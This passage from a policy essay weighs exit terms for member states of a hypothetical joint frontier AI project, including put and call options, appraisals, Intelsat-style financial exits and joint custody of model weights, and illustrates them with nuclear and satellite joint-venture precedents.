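Nobody can verify that the seller has deleted every copy of the model. Even with physical weapons, states have had to take each other's word. In RFE/RL's *How Russia Neutralized Ukraine’s Tactical Nuclear Weapons*, the former Ukrainian intelligence chief Oleksandr Skipalskiy recalls that the Russians showed Ukrainian observers a building where they said they processed the warheads, but didn't let anyone inside.

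Deletion would also hurt the smaller founders most, because the United States could more easily train a replacement. A threat to delete the model would therefore put more pressure on them than on the United States, unless the treaty stopped everyone from training a successor.

### Paying for restraint

Outsiders could instead pay the founders not to use the clause. In the example with three outsiders, A and B would give up a gain of 30 by staying together, so each outsider could pay 10 to avoid a harm of 20. But each would prefer the other two to pay. Jehiel and Moldovanu's 2005 survey describes two companies that would both pay to keep a newcomer out of their market. Each hopes the other will pay, so the newcomer sometimes gets in.

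The payments needn't be in cash. Jehiel and colleagues mention that when China agreed not to sell certain missiles to Arab countries, the United States lifted an embargo on satellite exports to China.

An AI project could involve far larger sums than Ukraine received. In an earlier example, the United States could use the clause to buy stakes worth $263 billion for about $87 billion. It would want at least $176 billion to give up that opportunity, more than half of what its partners could raise. Ukraine also had little to gain from keeping weapons it couldn't launch and could barely afford, whereas a frontier model would be useful to whoever controlled it.

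Paying for restraint can encourage the behaviour it is meant to prevent. Pifer thinks that Washington's early preoccupation with the warheads may have made them more valuable to Ukraine as a bargaining chip. Founders might likewise insist on a buy-sell clause just so that someone would pay them not to use it. A state that promised not to trigger the clause could also change its mind in the next dispute, whereas Ukraine could not take back warheads that had left the country. It would therefore be better to pay for the clause's removal than for a promise not to use it.

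MacAskill's draft uses a more durable kind of payment. The equity reserved for countries in good standing would be worth $175 billion if the project were valued at $1.75 trillion. A country would lose its benefits if it broke the rules, so it would have a continuing reason to keep its word. Ukraine had no comparable leverage over Russia, because the 1994 assurances didn't specify what would happen if Russia broke them.

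## Put and call options, and exits that pay a member without giving it the model

A forced sale does most of its harm by leaving one state in sole control of the model. Put and call options can avoid this because they fix the buyer in advance, and a treaty could make the project itself the buyer. A departing member would then be paid while the weights stayed where they were.

### Setting the price years ahead

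Suppose a founder paid $20 billion into a joint project, and its stake may now be worth $5 billion or $200 billion. If the founder holds a put at cost, it can sell the stake to the project for the $20 billion it paid. It will do so only if the stake is worth $5 billion, and the other members then lose $15 billion. If the project holds a call at cost, it can buy the stake for $20 billion. It will do so only if the stake is worth $200 billion, and the founder then loses $180 billion.

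If both values are equally likely, the stake is worth 102.5 on average. The put adds 7.5 to that, and the call takes away 90. A founder whose stake came with both options would always end up with 20, because one side or the other would always want the sale. In effect, the founder would have lent the project money without interest. A cautious finance ministry might accept that, but a government hoping to share in the profits would not.

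Under an independent appraisal, the founder would receive $5 billion or $200 billion, provided the valuer got it right. But a frontier model is hard to value, and a 30% error on the higher figure would be $60 billion, three times what the founder paid in.

A formula can avoid valuing the model by using only the project's accounts, for example original cost less depreciation. Suppose the founder's money paid for $10 billion of training runs, written off within a year, $8 billion of chips, written off over five years, and $2 billion of buildings, written off over 20. After two years the training runs count for nothing, the chips for $4.8 billion and the buildings for $1.8 billion, so the founder gets $6.6 billion regardless of what the model can do.

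| Price rule | Founder gets, if the stake is worth $5 billion | Founder gets, if the stake is worth $200 billion | What the members have to agree on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $20 billion | $20 billion | Past payments |
| Accurate appraisal | $5 billion | $200 billion | The model's value |
| Cost less depreciation | $6.6 billion | $6.6 billion | The accounts |

With a put at depreciated cost, a founder gains only 1.6 by leaving a failed project, compared with 15 under a put at cost, so it has much less reason to leave. It would lose more than 193 by leaving a successful project, but it can choose not to sell. A call at depreciated cost would let the project take a stake worth 200 for 6.6 without the founder's consent.

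### A call that prevents needless break-ups

Calls can still work well if the price is right. In Li and Wolfstetter's first example in the last section, a buy-sell clause let a partner with a new opportunity buy the other out for 0.7 and break up a partnership worth keeping. They prove that a simple call option avoids this. Each partner gets the right to buy the other's half at a price written into the contract, which is about 2.6 in this example under their formula.

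Suppose the partners have invested the best amount, and one of them finds an opportunity that doesn't need the other's skills. That partner gets 5.2 by buying and 2.2 by staying, so it buys. The other partner gets 2.6, which is also better than staying. If the opportunity does need the other's skills, the first partner gets 5.2 either way, so it has no reason to buy. If there is no valuable opportunity, it would take a loss by buying. The partners therefore have no reason to separate except when separation creates value, and because they expect this, they invest the best amount.

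A veto can also fix the buy-sell clause, but less reliably than a call option. In the paper's second example, where the partners had overinvested by 60%, a veto can work as well as the call. In the first example, the paper's formulas imply that a partner whose opportunity needed the other's skills would still break up the partnership about a third of the time, even at the best level of investment.

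The weakness of the call is its price of 2.6, which assumes that the opportunity is worth 6.1. If the opportunity turns out to be worth 20 and needs both partners' skills, the partner who found it would get 12.2 by staying and 19.1 by buying. That partner would therefore break up a partnership worth 24.4 to own a business worth 21.8, and the other partner would get 2.6 instead of 12.2. For a frontier model, an estimate wrong by a factor of three would not be unusual.

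Li and Wolfstetter report that practitioners usually think the right price is too hard to find. They suggest another reason for caution. Once both partners have invested, one could use its call option to replace the other with a newcomer who would accept a smaller share. The United States, for example, might replace Canada with a state that asked for fewer votes.

### Partners who all sell at once

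Puts are safer for the weaker partner, but they can ruin whoever has to pay. In 2006 Japan's Toshiba and two partners bought Westinghouse, an American maker of nuclear reactors, for $5.4 billion, according to City AM's *Shaw sells nuclear stake to Toshiba*. The American engineering firm Shaw took 20%, and the Japanese engineering firm IHI took 3%. In 2007 Toshiba sold 10% of Westinghouse to Kazatomprom, Kazakhstan's state-owned uranium company, for $540 million. All three partners held puts that obliged Toshiba to buy their shares.

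Shaw used its put first, in 2012, partly because of exchange rates. It had borrowed yen to buy its stake, and the yen had since risen from about 116 per dollar to 78. World Nuclear News' *Toshiba to buy Shaw's stake in Westinghouse* reports that Shaw's debt had grown by over $600 million in dollar terms, to almost $1.7 billion. The put guaranteed Shaw at least 96.7% of what it had borrowed, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Toshiba therefore had to pay about $1.6 billion for a stake that had cost roughly $1.1 billion, after the Fukushima accident had reduced demand for reactors. Nine founders drafting a treaty would need to choose the currency of its puts carefully.

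The other two puts came when Toshiba could least afford them. *Toshiba to purchase IHI's stake in Westinghouse* (Fujita, 2017) reported that IHI sold its 3% of Westinghouse for $157 million in February 2017, while Toshiba was trying to sell part or all of its memory-chip business to cover Westinghouse's losses. Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy in March. The losses left Toshiba with more liabilities than assets and threatened its stock-market listing.

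Kazatomprom could sell its stake in Westinghouse back to Toshiba for a fixed $522 million from 1 October, and it gave notice almost at once. World Nuclear News' *Toshiba makes first guarantee payments to US companies* (2017) notes that Toshiba had also promised up to $5.8 billion to the owners of two unfinished American power stations. Buying Kazatomprom's stake made Toshiba the sole owner of Westinghouse, but Toshiba had already lost control of the company in the bankruptcy.

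Kazatomprom did well by comparison, gaining a net $85 million after counting $103 million in dividends, according to Kazinform's *Kazatomprom sells its stake in Westinghouse Electric Company*. That is less than 2% a year over ten years, but it is a good result for a shareholder in a bankrupt company.

The founders of a joint AI project would face the same danger, because bad news about the model would make every put worth using and leave the project less able to pay. Suppose the eight smaller founders each paid in $20 billion, each stake is now worth $5 billion, and all eight hold puts at cost. The project would owe $160 billion for stakes worth $40 billion. With only $60 billion in cash, it could pay the first three founders in full and the other five nothing. Each founder would have a reason to leave before the others, even if it would rather stay. A rumour of a failed training run could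 start the rush, as rumours can at a bank.

The United States could easily afford to guarantee the puts, since $160 billion is about eight days of federal spending. But if it took the shares in return, it would end up as the only founder, as it would after an American buy-out.

### What an appraisal involves

When the German company Siemens left a joint venture with the French state-owned nuclear group Areva, the two companies took more than two years to settle the price. They had merged their reactor businesses in 2001, and Siemens held 34% of the combined company, Areva NP. On 27 January 2009, Siemens announced that it would exercise its put option because a minority stake gave it too little freedom, according to World Nuclear News' *Siemens confirms sale of Areva NP stake*.

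The contract required an independent expert to determine the stake's fair market value as of early 2009. In March 2011 the expert valued it at €1.62 billion, according to AREVA (2011), and Areva paid. Areva announced the figure four days after the Fukushima accident began, but the valuation date protected Siemens from any fall in value since 2009. That figure implied the whole company had been worth almost €4.8 billion. The French utility EDF later agreed to buy most of Areva NP's successor at a price that valued the whole business at €2.47 billion, although EDF's *Signing of definitive binding agreements for the sale of AREVA NP's activities* shows that the agreements treated a difficult Finnish reactor contract separately.

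A fixed valuation date would also help a joint AI project, because neither side could gain by waiting to see how the model turned out. But two years is a long time in frontier AI. At the pace METR reported in November 2026, the length of task that AI systems can complete would grow about a hundredfold in that time. The delay might make the valuer's job easier, since the old model's test results would be less secret and its commercial record would be known. However, the leaving member could still pick the valuation date by choosing when to give notice, so a host that knew about an unannounced failure could leave before others found out.

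Siemens also wanted to stay in the nuclear business. According to Areva's announcement of May 2011, Siemens began talks with Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, within days of giving notice. Areva started arbitration the April after the notice. In May 2011 the tribunal found that Siemens had broken the shareholders' agreement and ordered it to pay €648 million, 40% of the value of its stake. The contract had set that percentage, so the tribunal didn't have to work out how much harm the talks had done. But the tribunal limited the ban on Siemens competing with Areva NP to four years, ending in September 2013, as Siemens (2011) reported.

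A joint project could write a similar penalty into its treaty for a former member that trains a rival model. It could deduct the penalty from whatever it still owed that member, so it wouldn't have to collect money from a government. The size of the penalty would matter more than how it was collected. At the formula price of $6.6 billion, a 40% penalty would be about $2.6 billion, which would hardly deter a state determined to have its own frontier model.

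### Money without access

A state can also own part of a sensitive business without access to the technology. In 1973 Belgium, France, Iran, Italy and Spain founded Eurodif, a company that would enrich uranium at a plant in France. Only France had access to the enrichment technology. Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* reports that Iran lent the French atomic energy commission $1 billion in 1974, which would have entitled it to buy 10% of the plant's output. In 1977 Iran paid another $180 million for future supplies.

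After the revolution of 1979, Iran's new government cancelled the agreement and asked for its loan back with interest. France replied that Iran owed money for the orders it had cancelled. French companies went to court to seize the loan repayments, which led to the rulings on state immunity in *Islamic Republic of Iran and Others v. Société Eurodif and Others*. The dispute also became tied to unrelated politics, as French officials hoped a settlement would lead Iran to help free French hostages in Lebanon, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Hope for hostages in settlement of Iranian loan*.

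France and Iran settled at the end of 1991. Iran got back $1.6 billion and kept an indirect stake of 10%, through a 40% share in a holding company that owned a quarter of Eurodif. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) explained that the 1991 agreements gave Iran no access to the technology and no right to enriched uranium, so it could receive only dividends. Iran lost the dividends too in 2007, when the French government refused to let the holding company pay Iran's atomic energy organisation because the UN Security Council had sanctioned it.

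France thus kept a co-owner away from the technology for decades, and Iran eventually recovered its loan. But the settlement left Iran with a grievance. By 1991 it wanted nuclear fuel after all, and France refused to supply it because the old contract had expired the year before. Iran has cited this refusal as a reason to enrich its own uranium. A founder that lost access to a joint AI model might similarly conclude that it had to train its own.

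Iran is an extreme case, and a democratic ally would probably get its money sooner. But even friendly partners in Eurodif lacked access to the technology, and Arms Control Today points out that this could make it hard for them to judge decisions such as whether to invest in a new enrichment method. A founder in the same position would do better to sell its stake than to keep funding a project it couldn't assess.

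### Shares that follow use

Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which MacAskill models his project, let members reduce their stakes or leave without an appraisal or an auction. Its members were governments, or telephone companies that governments had chosen. Intelsat's 1971 Operating Agreement set each member's investment share equal to its share of total satellite use, with a minimum of 0.05%. Intelsat recalculated the shares every March and whenever a member joined or left. Members whose shares had risen then paid those whose shares had fallen.

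Intelsat priced a member's share from its accounts, taking the original cost of its assets, subtracting depreciation and debts, and adjusting the result if members had received too much or too little return on their capital. Suppose the assets cost $500 million, with $200 million of depreciation and $50 million of debts, and no adjustment was needed. Intelsat would be valued at $250 million. A member whose share fell from 10% to 6% would receive $10 million, and would be due another $15 million if it then left.

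The Intelsat Agreement of 1971 let any member withdraw on three months' notice. A member lost its votes as soon as its notice arrived, so it couldn't influence decisions it wouldn't have to pay for. It still had to pay its share of any contracts Intelsat had already authorised.

Intelsat paid a departing member out of its revenue, with interest, usually over the same period in which the remaining members would recover their own capital. These payments came after running costs and the other members' capital repayments, but before those members' returns on capital. Leaving first therefore brought little advantage. Similar terms in a joint AI project would prevent the rush to exit that a put option priced at cost could trigger.

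The obligation to pay for earlier contracts could make leaving an AI project very expensive. If the project had just signed contracts for the $1 trillion training run that MacAskill expects by the end of the decade, a founder with 1.875% of the equity would owe $18.75 billion on leaving, almost as much as it had paid in. Intelsat's board could excuse a departing member from some or all of this obligation. An AI treaty might limit the obligation to work that the project couldn't cancel.

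Copying Intelsat's link between use and votes would be a mistake. The state that used a model most would gain votes, and it would probably also be the keenest to deploy the next one quickly. Members could even run pointless tasks to increase their share. Intelsat's measure of use favoured its largest member, the United States. Forethought notes that it also counted long-distance domestic calls, which raised the American share because of places such as Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. Tying costs and profits to use, but not votes, would avoid the problem.

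Intelsat also shared inventions and technical information with its members, and those that left kept the rights they had already acquired. A treaty on a frontier model would have to end a departing member's rights, at least to the weights.

### Selling only the financial interest

These precedents suggest a much narrower exit than a buy-sell clause. A member could sell its financial interest to the project while the weights and keys stayed under the joint custody of the others. The main terms might be:

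- **Who buys:** only the project, which cancels the equity, so no member or outsider can acquire it.
- **Price:** original cost less depreciation, plus the leaver's former share of the project's profits for the next ten years.
- **Payment:** out of revenue, with interest, no faster than the remaining members recover their own capital.
- **Votes:** the leaver loses its votes, and no other member's share of the votes may rise above a fixed limit.
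- **Custody:** the leaver gets no copy of the weights and gives up its part of the key, and the others refresh theirs.
- **Later access:** the leaver keeps the rights of a country in good standing for as long as it follows the rules.

Like an appraisal, the share of profits ties the payout to the model's value, but nobody has to predict that value. The founder that paid $20 billion for 1.875% of the equity gets $6.6 billion plus interest if the project never makes a profit. If the project makes $500 billion a year in profit, the founder gets another $9.4 billion a year, or about $100 billion in all over the ten years. The host could try to hide profits by overpaying its contractor or undercharging its own government for using the model. A smaller share of revenue, with the government's use counted at the price other customers pay, would be harder to manipulate.

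The limit on votes is necessary because cancelling one member's equity increases everyone else's percentage. Intelsat divided a leaver's share among the remaining members in proportion to their stakes. With the shares in MacAskill's draft, the same rule would raise the United States from 52% to 61% if all eight smaller founders left. Forethought reports that Intelsat limited votes too, capping the American share at 40% from 1973, however much the United States used the satellites. A cap at 52% would keep the American majority that MacAskill considers necessary.

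Joint custody could survive a few departures. If Canada left, a two-thirds rule for unlocking the weights would still require six of the remaining eight founders, and if Japan left too, five of seven. If only two founders remained, both would have to agree, but a single remaining founder could unlock the weights alone. The treaty could require at least six key holders at all times and give any vacant part of the key to an independent custodian.

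The project should have a call option on a member's stake only in narrow circumstances, since a broad one would let the majority expel members for voting no. Intelsat automatically suspended a member's rights if a capital payment was three months late. After another three months, the other members could vote to treat that member as having withdrawn. An AI treaty could copy that rule. Intelsat's members could also expel a state for breaking other obligations, but in an AI project it would be safer to let a tribunal decide whether a state had broken them.

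Judged by the six conditions for a buy-sell clause, this exit does fairly well:

| Condition | How far the financial exit meets it |
|---|---|
| Comparable knowledge | Mostly. Audited accounts and later profits set the price, though a leaver may still misjudge what it is giving up. |
| Comparable money | Mostly. The leaver doesn't have to buy anyone out, but it owes its share of earlier contracts. |
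| Both sides allowed to buy | Mostly. No state acquires the model, but a government could still freeze the payments. |
| An asset that the seller can hand over | For the equity and votes, yes. Nobody can check that the leaver has erased its part of the key, and its researchers keep their know-how. |
| No serious harm to the loser or outsiders | Partly. No state becomes the sole owner, but the leaver loses its say in how the others use the model. |
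| Someone able to enforce the sale | Partly. A tribunal only has to order a payment, but the project still has to obey. |

Enforcement would be simpler than for a buy-out because nobody has to deliver the weights, but national courts might refuse to hear a claim against the project, since governments usually grant international organisations immunity, as Intelsat's members did. The treaty should therefore send disputes over money to arbitration. When Intelsat's permanent agreement replaced a temporary one, Intelsat had to buy out any members that didn't sign. If a former member disputed the amount for more than a year, Intelsat had to keep its offer open and set the money aside. An AI project could do the same and place the money in a third country, where the host state would find it harder to freeze.

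Arbitration should also bind a member that leaves. Under the Intelsat Agreement, a dispute that arose after a state had left could go to arbitration only if that state agreed. With such a rule, a former member of an AI project could refuse arbitration over whether it had trained a forbidden model.

Paying the leaver in instalments would give it a reason to keep its promises, because the project could stop paying if a tribunal found a breach. This incentive would be strongest when the project was doing well, since the leaver could then lose most of $100 billion. It would weaken as fewer payments remained. It would also be weak if the project was failing, although the knowledge the leaver took with it would then probably be less valuable.

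### What the money doesn't settle

This exit doesn't resolve the disagreement that made a member want to leave, and it can let the other side win. If Britain, Canada, Germany and Japan had blocked a deployment, the other five founders could go ahead once any two of them left, just as they could after buying two out. So a government that thinks the model is dangerous would be foolish to give up its vote for money.

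The exit therefore suits a founder that can no longer afford the training runs, has lost interest, or objects to something unrelated to safety. Germany, for example, might leave after losing a dispute about which company should build the next model. For a safety dispute, the founders would still need mediation, an independent technical panel or a default rule, such as keeping the current model in use until they agree.

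If the exit formula paid very little, a founder might stay and obstruct the project because it couldn't afford to leave. If it paid very well, the five founders that wanted the deployment might persuade two objectors to take the money. A treaty could reduce the risk of such buyouts by continuing to count a leaver's vote on any decision that was pending when it gave notice, contrary to Intelsat's rule. The others would then have to settle that dispute without gaining from its departure. The treaty would also have to stop a leaver from selling that vote, for instance by fixing it as a no unless a safety panel recommended otherwise.

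Money can't replace all the protection that membership gives. A founder inside the project can see test results, argue for safeguards and help block an unsafe release. After leaving, it would have to rely on the promise that nobody will use the project's AI against it. It could keep some protection if the treaty gave former members advance notice of new deployments and let their assessors inspect safety tests for several years. But the host might reasonably refuse to show its latest work to a state that was free to start a rival project.

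### Property that an ordinary clause could handle

A conventional buy-sell clause could still work for some of the members' assets. The best candidates are those that have a market price, that either side may legally own, and that are not needed to control the model.

An office building is the easiest case for a buyout. Suppose state-owned companies from Germany and Japan each hold half of a Dutch company that owns an office building. Both could hire valuers and get a bank loan, and a Dutch court could order the transfer of the shares. The seller couldn't keep a secret copy of the building and could rent another. With two equal owners, even a Russian roulette clause would be reasonable.

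The building that houses a data centre is less straightforward, because a state that bought the only site able to run the model could raise the rent or evict the project. The clause should therefore require any buyer to honour the project's lease, and should exclude sites that hold the weights or a kill switch. A long-term contract to buy electricity needs the same protection. It has a market price, but the project may be unable to find another five gigawatts if the new owner sells the power to someone else. Leaving out the chips would be safer, since transferring them may need American approval.

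The members might also set up a subsidiary to sell low-risk services, such as translation or tutoring, using an older model. The subsidiary could send requests to the project's computers without holding the weights. A buyer of the subsidiary would get its customers, staff and brand. The buyer would also need a licence to keep using the model, with a price and duration that the project couldn't change after the sale. Otherwise it could end up like TikTok's new owners, who depend on ByteDance for their algorithm. Once equally capable open-weight models were available, the buyer could switch to one, and the sale would have little strategic importance.

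Partners on good terms may not need a clause for such sales. Kazatomprom, for example, announced that it would sell its stake of just under half in a Russian-Kazakh enrichment venture to its Russian partner for about $100 million, according to World Nuclear News' *Kazatomprom to sell stake in enrichment JV*. Kazatomprom described the sale as a commercial decision.

Even a clause for an office building would need careful wording about debts. A state that sells its half of a building should get the lender's written release before it hands over the shares, to avoid the trouble Haley and Valinote had with loan guarantees.
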